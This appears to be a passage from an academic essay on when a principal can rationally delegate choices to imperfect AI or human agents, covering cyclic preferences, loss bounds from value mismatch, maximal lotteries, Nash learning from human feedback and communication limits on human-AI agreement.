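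If the agent would also pay to go round the cycle, it can't pass at all. Suppose the surveyor would spend a dollar of the principal's money on each swap. She must then value the cabin minus a dollar at least as much as home, so she must value the cabin itself more than home. By the same reasoning, she must value the boat more than the cabin and home more than the boat, but no three values can satisfy all three conditions.

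The argument also covers some agents that may be perfectly rational. One such agent has a preferential gap between an apple and an orange. It tosses a coin to choose between them, and still does so if the apple comes with a dime. To delegate both choices, the principal would have to be indifferent in both cases, which is impossible if she wants the dime. Another agent has Buchak's aversion to risk but shares the principal's credences and assigns the same utility to each outcome as she does. In the Allais problem it picks the sure million, worth 1 to her, over a lottery worth 1.09, so she shouldn't hand over every decision to this agent either.

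A language model that samples its answers from a probability distribution also fails the test, because it has some chance, however small, of picking the worse option. Buchanan and Foster point out that at any temperature above zero, every token in the vocabulary has a positive probability. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that didn't stand for either portfolio. With random sampling, even a model whose scores matched the principal's utilities exactly would fail, as would one that tried to ruin her.

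For all these agents, Herrmann and colleagues are right that the requirement is no weaker than it is for ideal ones.

### A context-dependent agent that passes

The argument fails for agents that don't ignore states they have ruled out. Suppose two states are equally likely and the agent can see which one holds. The numbers below are the principal's utilities.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
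|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1 |

When the menu contains only a and b, the agent always picks b. From every other menu, it picks the option that is best for the principal in the actual state.

The principal never loses by delegating to this agent. If the menu is a and b, she would have picked b herself, so she gets 1 either way. On any other menu, the agent does as well as anyone could. But if she learned that the agent had seen state 1, she would prefer a, and the agent would still pick b. Universal delegation is therefore rational even without posterior agreement.

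The proof fails here because it has to isolate the agent's mistake by changing what happens in other states, and doing so makes the mistake disappear. If we change the outcomes of both options in state 2 to 5, the agent still has to choose between 1 and 0 in state 1, but now it chooses correctly. Its mistake depends on what a and b would have yielded in state 2, even though it knows that state 2 isn't actual.

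The exception is harmless only because the principal would have chosen b anyway. If b yielded 0.5 in state 2, always picking it would be worth 0.25 to her, and she would do better to pick a herself. An assistant might be harmless in the same way if it usually acted on what it knew but sometimes went along with the option its user was already leaning towards. On this menu, its user would gain 1 instead of the 1.5 she could have had, but she would do no worse than if she decided alone.

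So posterior agreement is not a minimum requirement for every possible agent, and the claim that the difficulty only gets worse is false as a general rule. But the counterexample gives little reassurance to anyone who wants to delegate to a real system. It works because the agent's lapses happen to match the principal's own uninformed choices, and there is no reason to expect this of a model that tends to pick whichever option comes first.

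Context dependence also makes agreement about pairs of options less useful. If an ideal agent agrees with the principal about every pair, it will pick her favourite from any larger menu. A context-dependent agent could agree with her about every pair and still pick the worst of three. Ten options form 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more, so agreement is harder to check than it is with an ideal agent.

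### How much disagreement costs

The universal test doesn't measure how much a disagreement costs. For an ideal agent that shares the principal's credences, there is a simple limit. Suppose their utilities for any outcome differ by at most $e$. Let a be the best option by her utility function $u$, and b the one the agent picks using its own function $V$. Then

$$E\big(u(a)\big) - E\big(u(b)\big) = E\big(u(a) - V(a)\big) + E\big(V(a) - V(b)\big) + E\big(V(b) - u(b)\big) \le 2e$$

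The first and last terms are each at most $e$, and the middle one can't be positive because the agent picked b, so the loss can be as large as $2e$ but no larger. If the principal values the boat at 102 and home at 100, and the surveyor values both at 101, then $e$ is 1. The surveyor may choose home, and the principal then loses 2.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) contains a version of this argument that allows for an imperfect agent. If the agent's choice falls short of the best option by up to $\eta$ on its own scale, the limit on the principal's loss becomes $2e + \eta$. The same proof shows that this limit depends on how much the difference between the two utility functions varies across options. The principal loses nothing if the agent values everything 5 units more than she does. If a surveyor agrees with her except that he values her staying at home at 101 instead of 100, she can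 lose at most 1 per decision.

This gives a much more useful answer than the universal test. The surveyor's inspection raised the value of the principal's choice by 22, from 110 to 132. She therefore does at least as well by delegating that choice to any ideal surveyor whose utilities are within 11 of hers, provided she would accept his credences. Nearly all of these surveyors would fail the universal test.

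The condition about credences matters because if the surveyor's credence that the boat is seaworthy is off by 0.1, his estimate of its expected utility is off by 18. His choice between the boat and home could then leave her worse off by up to 18 in expected utility, even if they had identical values. The limit also doesn't apply to the agent with Buchak's aversion to risk. That agent left the principal worse off by 0.09 even though $e$ was zero.

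In a long task, small differences can also accumulate within a single decision. AI researchers often describe the goal with a reward function, which scores each step, and compare policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the distance between two reward functions limits the difference in total value they give any policy, which in turn limits the loss from choosing a policy by the wrong function. Suppose each step counts 5% less than the one before, and the two functions differ by at most 0.01 at each step. Over the whole task they can differ by up to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so choosing a policy by the wrong function can lose up to 0.4 in total value.

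All these figures assume a common scale, but utilities have no natural one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that two reward functions can be far apart numerically and still rank every policy the same way, if one is a positive multiple of the other. Two functions can also be almost equal and rank policies in opposite orders, if all the rewards are tiny. Skalse and colleagues remove differences that don't affect the ranking and put both functions on a standard scale before measuring the distance between them. They prove that the worst possible loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of this distance. The worst loss therefore shrinks roughly in proportion as an agent's values approach the principal's, with no threshold of near-perfect alignment below which delegation suddenly becomes dangerous.

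### When the agent errs only on close calls

The limit of $2e$ assumes that the agent maximises a utility function. Agents with cyclic or context-dependent choices need a different measure, such as the size of their mistakes. Suppose an agent always picks the option the principal values more when the two values differ by more than $d$, but may pick either option otherwise. Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2015) study this model in *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, with human judgments and sports tournaments in mind. The model allows cycles. For example, if three options are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the principal and $d$ is 1, the agent might pick the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

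How much such an agent loses depends on how someone sets up its choices. Suppose it considers $m$ options one at a time, keeping the winner of each comparison. If the best option comes first and each later option is worse than the one before it by exactly $d$, the agent may switch every time and lose $(m-1)d$. It can't lose more, since it makes $m-1$ comparisons and loses at most $d$ in each.

If the agent instead compares every pair, and the principal takes the option with the most wins, she loses at most $2d$, however many options there are. Suppose option x is more than $2d$ worse than option y. Anything that x beats is at most $d$ better than x, so it is more than $d$ worse than y, and y beats it too. Since y also beats x, y has more wins than x, so x can't have the most. Ajtai and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can guarantee a loss below $2d$, because the agent's preferences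 among three options may form a cycle, and its comparisons then give the principal no way to tell which option is best.

| Method, with 100 options | Comparisons | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the winner of each pair | 99 | 99d |
| Compare every pair | 4,950 | 2d |
| Ajtai and colleagues' shorter method | at most 2,000 | 2d |

An agent with cyclic preferences can therefore be quite safe to use for a single choice from a fixed list, if the principal controls the procedure.

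Repeated trading is much more dangerous when the agent errs on close calls. An ideal agent never accepts a swap that is worse by its own utilities. However many swaps it makes, its final holding is at least as good as its first by those utilities, so the principal loses at most $2e$ in total. If the agent errs on close calls, each swap can cost the principal up to $d$, so $n$ swaps can cost her up to $nd$. With a $d$ of one cent and 10,000 trades a day, that is up to $100 a day. Comparing every pair doesn't help, because a trader can keep making new offers, each slightly worse than the last.

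This is the best argument for thinking that irrationality makes delegation harder. A small difference in values stays small over a long series of trades if the agent is consistent, but small inconsistencies can add up without limit. (Separate decisions are another matter. A thousand unrelated choices could cost the principal $2{,}000e$ even with an ideal agent.)

Small mistakes can do even more harm when several agents interact. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, for any size of mistake, there is a game in which perfectly rational agents all get their best possible outcome, but agents that make mistakes of that size can end up close to the worst. They add that mistakes do less harm in many games.

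A principal can limit these losses by restricting what the agent may do. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who can't say how likely different states are. She chooses how much discretion to grant to minimize her largest regret across states, where regret is how much worse she does than she could have done in that state. The agent in the paper is self-interested rather than inconsistent, but similar restrictions would help with an inconsistent agent. For example, a limit of 50 trades a day keeps the daily loss below $50d$.

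### What a principal would have to measure

To apply the general version of the theorem, the person delegating needs to know whether the agent ignores states that have been ruled out. Researchers could test a language model by telling it which of two states holds, then changing only the options' payoffs in the other state. If its choices change, the proof doesn't apply to it. The known effects of order and stray remarks make such a change likely, but they aren't direct evidence of it.

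To use the $2e$ limit, she needs the largest difference in utilities across all the options the agent might choose, not just an average over a sample. Skalse and colleagues warn that a test set only shows how well two reward functions match on cases like those in the set, and that an agent pursuing one of the functions tends to move into different cases. Even their own measure is hard to estimate when the possible situations form a continuum. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two reward functions whose true distance was zero, compared with 1.7 for two that were exact opposites. Their estimates put the functions in the right order, but she couldn't use them to set a limit on her losses.

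An agent's mistakes are harder to estimate than its values. Sourbut and colleagues found in simulations that alignment was much easier to infer from limited data than capability. Judging how far an agent falls short requires comparing what it achieved with what it could have achieved, and the better outcome may never occur.

Buchanan and Foster's results give a rough idea of $d$ for models choosing portfolios. For each model, they estimated how much the gap between its scores grows with each unit of utility, where a unit is worth roughly one percentage point of return. The estimate was 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 1, and with order effects removed, these estimates imply that Gemma picks the worse of two portfolios 1% of the time when they differ by 3.1 units. Llama would pick the worst portfolio in the experiment over the best about 18% of the time,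 so no useful $d$ exists for it. At a temperature of zero, Llama's remaining mistakes would come from its preference for whatever is listed first. If that preference were always as strong as it was between identical portfolios, Llama would err only between portfolios that differ by less than about 8.5 units.

But those units measure the model's utility, and the limits require the principal's. In Llama's fitted utilities, a portfolio with a 2% return and a 10% standard deviation scores less than one unit higher than a portfolio with an 18% return and a 40% standard deviation. At a temperature of zero, the model would pick whichever came first because the utilities are so close. If it picked the 2% portfolio, a principal who cared only about expected return would lose 16 percentage points.

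## What if the person delegating has cyclic preferences?

All the results so far about when to delegate rely on the principal's utility function, and a principal with cyclic preferences doesn't have one. Suppose she prefers a year on the boat to a year in the cabin, the cabin to staying at home, and home to the boat. Whichever of the three an agent picks, she would rather have one of the others, so she can't be willing to hand over this decision.

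Even a perfect copy of her fails the universal test. The copy satisfies posterior agreement, because it agrees with her about every pair of options. That would be enough if she were an ideal principal, but she has no favourite among the three options for the copy to pick. An ideal agent can't even satisfy posterior agreement, because its preferences are never cyclic. Every agent fails, so she can't use the test to tell a careful surveyor from one who wants to sink the boat.

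She could use a weaker standard and ask only whether the agent would do better than she would alone. But if she decides by comparing two options and then comparing the winner with the third, she ends up with whichever option she considers last. By her own preferences, an agent that picks the cabin therefore does better than she would if she considers home last, but worse if she considers the boat last.

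Some apparent cycles don't cause this trouble. The adviser whose favourite meeting place depends on where she is teaching has a consistent ranking each day, so an agent that knows the day can follow it. A real cycle may cover only some of the options. If the menu includes a leaking tent that the principal likes less than the boat, the cabin and home, an agent that picks the tent has clearly made a mistake. Voting theorists use the term Smith set for the smallest group of options that each beat everything outside it. The principal can require the agent to stay within that set, but this doesn't help it choose among the boat, the cabin and home.

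### Choosing by lottery

One solution is to accept the cycle and let the agent choose at random, with carefully set probabilities. Peter Fishburn published the theory behind this in 1982. Ordinary utility assigns a number to each option, but Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility assigns a number, $\phi(x,y)$, to each pair. It measures how strongly a person prefers x to y, and $\phi(y,x) = -\phi(x,y)$. To compare two lotteries p and q, she averages over the pairs of options they might produce:

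$$\phi(p,q) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,\phi(x,y)$$

The person delegating prefers p to q if $\phi(p,q)$ is positive. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) notes that expected utility is the special case in which $\phi(p,q) = u(p) - u(q)$.

Suppose the principal prefers the boat to the cabin with strength 1, the cabin to home with strength 2, and home to the boat with strength 3. As with any cycle, no ordinary utilities fit these numbers. Now let the agent pick the boat with probability 1/3, the cabin with probability 1/2 and home with probability 1/6. Comparing this lottery with each option gives:

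- against the boat: 1/2 × (−1) + 1/6 × 3 = 0
- against the cabin: 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) = 0
- against home: 1/3 × (−3) + 1/2 × 2 = 0

So she doesn't prefer any of the options, or any other mixture of them, to the lottery. Each option's probability is proportional to the strength of her preference between the other two.

Only the ratios between the strengths matter, and she can work them out from her choices between lotteries. With these numbers, she is indifferent between the boat and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the cabin and a 1/4 chance of home. This means her preference for home over the boat is three times as strong as her preference for the boat over the cabin.

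An unbeaten lottery of this kind, called a maximal lottery, always exists when the number of options is finite. To see why, imagine a game in which two players each name an option, and the second pays the first $\phi(x,y)$. The game treats both players alike, so neither can have an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some lottery at least breaks even on average against anything the opponent does. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, show that preferences fit Fishburn's formula if they are continuous, satisfy a symmetry condition, and are convex, which implies that someone who prefers two lotteries to a third also prefers any mixture of the two. Neither transitivity nor independence is necessary. (For options whose outcomes are independent of each other, the formula coincides with regret theory.)

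The principal can now grade agents by how strongly she prefers the best alternative to what they do.

| What the agent does | Alternative she likes best | Strength of that preference |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the boat | Home | 3 |
| Always picks home | Cabin | 2 |
| Always picks the cabin | Boat | 1 |
| Picks each a third of the time | Cabin or home | 1/3 |
| Uses the maximal lottery | None | 0 |

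A copy of her that compares the options in pairs, in a random order, picks each option a third of the time. It does much better than an agent that always picks the boat, though the universal test can't distinguish them. An ideal agent with its own utilities for the three options is a poor choice here, because it has no reason to choose at random unless it is indifferent or cares about following her instructions. The expected utility of a lottery is an average of the options' utilities, so it never exceeds the utility of the best option.

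Brandl and Brandt argue that lotteries also answer the money pump. If a person can choose from all mixtures of the three options, she can pick her favorite mixture and won't be tempted to exchange it. But this holds only until the draw. Half the time she draws the cabin, and she would then pay to swap it for the boat. She can foresee that she will pay for a swap whatever she draws, even though the swaps gain her nothing by her preferences before the draw. The holder of the free lottery ticket in Gustafsson's argument is in the same position.

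Delegation can help with this. If the principal authorises the agent to draw and act at once, nobody can offer her a swap in between. But she must then accept a result she would gladly have changed. People with cyclic preferences face the same difficulty when they try to stick to a plan.

### When the principal is a group

Cycles are even harder to avoid when the principal is a committee, a company or the public. In Condorcet's example, three voters with consistent preferences produce a majority cycle. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), David McGarvey proved in 1953 that any complete pattern of wins and losses between options can result from majority votes in some group. So a group can fail the universal test by having cyclic preferences even if every member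 is an ideal agent.

Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates who must divide a national budget between education, transport, health and the military. They have four proposals.

| Number of delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. If the strength of each preference is its margin of victory, the maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C 2/3. Instead of drawing lots, the delegates can split the money in these proportions. Health, for instance, gets 20% under A, 40% under B and 30% under C, so it gets 30% overall.

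Splitting means the principal won't want to swap after a draw. But it isn't always possible. For example, paying a third of the price of a year's lease on a boat doesn't give the principal a third of the pleasure. Even with budgets, the method assumes that a department's funding has no diminishing returns and that spending on one department doesn't change the value of spending on another.

There is a good case that maximal lotteries are the right rule for groups that vote on pairs. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that they are the only rule that meets two consistency conditions. One requires that if two groups separately reach the same result, they also reach it when they vote together. The other implies that nobody can change the result by adding copies of an existing proposal. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) points out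 that there is only one maximal lottery when the number of voters is odd and none of them is ever indifferent.

The main drawback is that a margin of votes measures how many people prefer an option, not how much they care. If 51 members slightly prefer A and 49 would be ruined by it, A still wins. This differs from the single principal's case, where the strengths of preference came from her own choices between lotteries.

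### Nash learning from human feedback

AI developers face the same problem when they train a language model on the judgments of many people. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, which gives each answer a single score, and then train the language model to write answers with high scores. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can represent a group's majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle.

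Scoring answers can produce context-dependent preferences even without a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. With enough data, the usual reward model ranks answers by how often they win against a randomly chosen alternative. Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the trained model favours red, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. The training method therefore makes the choice between red and blue depend on whether green is included, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

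Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training on the comparisons directly. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that a person prefers an answer from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

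$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. For a single prompt with a finite list of answers, it is a maximal lottery.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups of people, each of which cares about only one comparison. The first prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups made up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a model trained to maximise reward would always give answer 1. If the shares shifted to 34%, 33% and 33%, it would always give answer 2. The Nash solution barely changes. It gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32% in the first population, and 33%, 33% and 34% in the second.

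During training, the language model writes one answer, and a blend of the current model and its starting version writes another. The preference model compares them, and its estimate is the reward. A penalty also keeps the model close to its starting version, so the result is only approximately a maximal lottery. Munos and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the procedure, with a separate adjustable probability for every answer, converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. They then trained models to summarise text, and another language model, acting as judge, chose one Nash-trained model's summaries over those of a conventionally trained model 60% of the time. They warn that this comparison isn't fair, because the two methods used different learned models of human preference.

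Later work has made the method more practical. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in a simple form of self-play, adds a stabilising step and applies the modified method to language models. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models, which are often used to generate images.

This matters more if cycles are common. Liu and colleagues assume that each person's ranking of $n$ answers is partly random, and show that as $n$ grows, a cycle among the answers becomes almost certain. With three people judging, the chance that one answer beats all the others falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 100 answers to 10,000 cuts it to about a tenth. But people agree about many answers, such as those that are rude or plainly false, so the model may overestimate how often there is no clear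 winner.

If 51% of people prefer one answer to each of the others, the exact solution in Nash learning is to give that answer every time, which does little for the minority. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method still finds the winning answer when the preference model gets the size of every majority wrong, as long as it correctly predicts which answer the majority prefers in each pair. The paper also proves that no smooth transformation of the pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target, such as giving each answer in proportion to its support.

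*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, which is that when people's choices closely follow their values, no rule that sees only anonymous pairwise choices has a meaningfully better worst-case guarantee for total welfare than the maximal lottery. But the paper also warns that near-copies of an answer can affect the lottery, although exact copies don't. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases. Each user also still gets only one answer from the lottery, and when the answers form a cycle, a majority would have preferred some other answer to whichever one she gets.

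### Correcting the preferences

Another solution is to treat the cycle as a mistake. Many behavioural economists assume that people have true preferences, which they would act on if they had full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. An agent could try to work out the principal's true preferences and serve those.

In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach for assuming that every fallible person has a consistent, rational agent inside, and that psychological errors distort this agent's wishes. They argued that psychology gives no account of how the inner agent would form its preferences. For example, a diner might choose cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. She may know all about both and have plenty of self-control, but simply fancy whichever she sees first, in which case correcting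 her errors wouldn't uncover a preference between them.

The principal's own cycle shows how little her choices reveal. Three rankings each explain her choices with a single mistake.

| Supposed true ranking | Her supposed mistake | What the agent should pick |
|---|---|---|
| Boat, cabin, home | Choosing home over the boat | Boat |
| Cabin, home, boat | Choosing the boat over the cabin | Cabin |
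| Home, boat, cabin | Choosing the cabin over home | Home |

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to choose where she will spend a year, and she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. One way to remove the cycle is to treat one of these preferences as a mistake and reverse it. Reversing her preference for C over A puts A first, reversing A over B puts B first, and reversing B over C puts C first. Whoever decides which preference was the mistake therefore also decides where she goes. If the agent makes that decision, it can justify sending her to any of the three places.

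It might seem that more data would settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it wouldn't, even if an observer could predict everything a person does. They describe a person by a reward function, $R$, for what she values, and a planner, $p$, which turns values into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$, and many pairs produce the same behaviour. At least three are absurd but fit anyone perfectly:

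- she values nothing and follows a fixed rule;
- she values exactly the actions she takes, and chooses perfectly;
- she hates exactly the actions she takes, and always chooses the worst.

Scientists usually choose between such rival explanations by preferring the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of a person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, and the absurd ones contain little else, so they are among the simplest. A sensible account of her values and biases is longer. It is also about as long as an account in which she has the opposite values and pursues them in the opposite way.

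This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. But its conclusion is only that an observer needs some assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong. People make such assumptions all the time and, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, often agree about who is being irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a list of known biases won't be enough, because a bias missing from the list will distort the inferred values.

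The principal's considered opinion about her own choices presumably deserves weight. An agent could show her the cycle and ask which choice she wants to change. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, many people revised choices that conflicted with rules they had endorsed. Her answer may still depend on how the question is worded, so someone with no stake in the decision should ask it. Correction makes much less sense for a group, because majority voting can produce a cycle even when no member has made a mistake.

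### Keeping only the unambiguous choices

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare without a theory of their true preferences. They count x as unambiguously better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is also available. If her choice between them depends on the menu, the order or the wording, neither is unambiguously better.

Suppose the principal picks the boat when all three options are on the menu. The boat is then unambiguously better than the cabin, because she never picks the cabin when she could have the boat. The cabin is unambiguously better than home for the same reason. But the ranking of the boat and home is ambiguous, because she picks home when choosing between those two but the boat when choosing among all three. Unambiguous rankings can never form a cycle, because if every option in a cycle were unambiguously worse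 than the one before it, she could not pick anything from a menu of all of them.

The principal can now use a weaker test, which an agent passes if it never picks an option when something unambiguously better is available. A perfect copy of her always passes, because whatever she picks from a menu can't be unambiguously worse than anything else on it. An agent fails if it picks the cabin or home when all three options are available. It may pick either the boat or home when those are the only two options.

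This test can be far too easy to pass. If her choice from the three depends on which option comes first, no option in the cycle is unambiguously better than another, so the agent may choose any of them. For a group, the closest equivalent is to reject an option only if every member prefers some other option. Each of the four budget proposals is some delegate's favourite, so this rule rejects none of them, not even D, which 90 of the 100 delegates rank below both A and C.

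Occasional mistakes cause the same problem. If someone picks the boat over the tent 99 times and the tent over the boat once, a strict reading treats her preference between them as ambiguous. Bernheim and Rangel allow choices to be excluded if she made them because she misunderstood her options, but this requires evidence about which choices those were, so their approach still involves some of the difficulty of correcting preferences.

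The test also depends on what counts as a menu. Suppose an agent acting for the principal is caught in a money pump and trades around the cycle until it has the boat again but three dollars less. Each trade passes the test because she would have made it too, but she would never choose the boat and a three-dollar loss over the boat alone. She should therefore apply the test to the whole series of trades, not to each trade separately.

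### Which repair to use

The three methods can give different answers for the same agent. Suppose the principal picks the boat when offered all three options and decides, on reflection, that she was wrong to choose home over the boat.

| What the agent does | Strongest preference for an alternative | Place in her corrected ranking | Unambiguous choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the boat | 3 | First | Passes |
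| Always picks the cabin | 1 | Second | Fails |
| Always picks home | 2 | Third | Fails |

An agent that always picks the boat is the worst of the three if she keeps the cycle, and the best if she corrects it. She therefore has to decide whether to keep the cycle before she can compare agents.

If she sees the cycle as a mistake, she should correct it herself and then use the ordinary standards for delegation. This will probably suit most people, since few defend their cycles once they notice them. If she stands by all three choices, a lottery is the only method here that gives weight to all of them, but she needs to know how strong her preferences are and be willing to accept the result. If she can't decide, she can let the agent rule out unambiguously worse options and make the remaining choice herself.

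Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather judge an assistant by the standards of its role than by how well it matches a person's preferences, partly because those preferences change and conflict. The principal can expect a surveyor to report faults honestly, disclose his fees and ask before spending her money, whichever option she ends up with. These standards distinguish the careful surveyor from the saboteur, though they don't settle where she should spend the year.

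She may also be able to avoid the problem by delegating less. The cycle causes trouble only when the agent has to choose among all three options or make a series of trades between them. If the boat is no longer for sale, the agent only needs to know that she prefers the cabin to home.

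## Which other results about ideal agents carry over to real ones?

Posterior agreement is not a minimum requirement for every agent, although Herrmann and colleagues expected it to be. Other results about ideal agents may not carry over to real ones either. These results include limits on what even ideal agents can do and guarantees about what ideal agents can or will do. Limits are easier to apply to real agents than guarantees are, though not as easy as researchers sometimes assume.

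### How much communication agreement takes

Suppose several people and AI systems have to agree about how good or bad various outcomes are. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much they would have to tell each other. There are $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ tasks. Each task has $D$ possible states and a function $f$ that gives every state a score from 0 to 1, such as how harmful an answer would be. The agents start with their own credences, which may differ, and with some private information. They send each other messages about their estimates of the score and update by Bayes' rule. They have reached agreement if, for every task and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

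$$\Pr\big(|E_i(f) - E_k(f)| \le \varepsilon\big) > 1 - \delta$$

Here $E_i(f)$ is agent $i$'s final estimate of the score, $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement the agents can tolerate, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure they can tolerate.

Nayebi proves that for some tasks and starting credences, any procedure needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication. Doubling the number of tasks doubles this minimum. Doubling the number of agents quadruples it, much as it roughly quadruples the number of pairs that have to agree. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it.

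For modest numbers, this bound is a small obstacle. It leaves out a constant factor, but if that factor is 1, ten agents with 1,000 tasks and a tolerance of 0.01 need about 664,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, the size of a plain-text document of about 14,000 words. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only if the number of tasks is astronomical. This could happen if every possible situation needed its own objective, since 100 yes-or-no facts can describe about $10^{30}$ different situations. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a short list of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all human values.

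He also proves two stronger bounds for narrower classes of procedure. One adds a term $\nu$ for the distance between the agents' starting credences, but $\nu$ is at most 1 in this theorem, so it less than doubles the bound once $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. The other replaces $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with $D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)$, which can be very large when there are many states. It applies to agents that first construct a shared set of starting credences in a particular way, using messages in which each bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor.

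There is also a guarantee. Ideal agents can always reach agreement eventually, after at most on the order of $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages.

### Why the limit binds slower agents

Nayebi's ideal agents have unlimited computing power, which no person or AI system has. The general bound still applies to agents that fall short only in this respect. If such agents had a procedure for reaching agreement with fewer bits than the bound requires, ideal agents could run it too, but the theorem proves that no such procedure exists for them. The same argument applies to noisy messages, since ideal agents could add the noise themselves.

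The argument doesn't cover every kind of imperfection. An ideal agent can copy another agent's messages but not its beliefs, because an ideal agent's beliefs must follow from its own starting credences and evidence. For example, agents that ignore all evidence and estimate every score as 0.5 agree perfectly without exchanging any bits, which ideal agents with conflicting evidence can't do.

That kind of agreement is useless, but a similar shortcut can be useful. Suppose a principal has 100 assistants that adopt whatever score she announces. With a tolerance of 0.01, she needs to send each of them about 7 bits per task, so the total number of bits grows with $N$ rather than $N^2$. If the scores measure what she wants, she may want her assistants to behave this way. Ideal agents would do the same only if their starting credences already made her the authority on the question, and the theorem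 concerns the worst possible starting credences. Nayebi writes that "no amount of computational power or rationality" can avoid the overhead of alignment. Even if that is true, agents that are irrational in certain ways, such as adopting any score they are given, can avoid it.

The imperfect agents in his own theorems are much closer to the ideal. They estimate expectations by sampling, and their messages contain some noise. He calls the most demanding version "total Bayesian wannabes", extending a term from the economist Robin Hanson. An observer who applied any yes-or-no test to their conversation would get a "yes" almost exactly as often as with ideal agents. Each of these agents still has a single score for every state, and more computing power brings it closer to the ideal. But no set of scores matches cyclic preferences, and an agent with such preferences might keep them however long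 it had to think.

The imperfect agents could be far slower. For two agents with the same starting credences, one task and very loose tolerances, Nayebi's formula gives a number of calculations about 19 trillion digits long. But this is an upper bound for his method, so it doesn't rule out a much faster procedure.

Nayebi also proves a minimum number of samples for procedures in which the agents learn about each other's credences by sampling before they talk. If their credences differ by $\nu$, they may need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples. For example, if one agent thinks a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance and another thinks it is impossible, they would typically need about a million samples to notice the difference. Nayebi concludes that people who oversee AI systems should concentrate on dangerous cases instead of checking all cases evenly. This seems right for any overseer who learns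 by sampling, whether or not she is a good Bayesian, because she can't learn from a rare case that never appears in her sample.

### Turning down a trustworthy expert

Guarantees can fail even when the departure from the ideal is small and arguably rational. Suppose a principal can take a sure 5 or a bet that pays 10 or 0 at even odds, measured in her own utility. She is risk-averse in Buchak's sense and gives a probability $p$ of getting at least a certain payoff a weight of $p^2$. The bet is worth 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 to her, so she would take the sure 5.

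Now an expert offers to choose for her. He has the same starting credences, utilities and attitude to risk as she does, and he also has a signal that predicts the result of the bet correctly 80% of the time. If the signal is good, the bet is worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, and he takes it. If the signal is bad, the bet is worth 0.4, and he takes the sure 5. By delegating, she therefore gets 10 with probability 0.4, 5 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.1. To her, this is worth

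$$0.9^2 \times 5 + 0.4^2 \times 5 = 4.85$$

She prefers the sure 5, so she turns the expert down. An expected-utility principal with the same utilities would get 6.5 by delegating and would accept.

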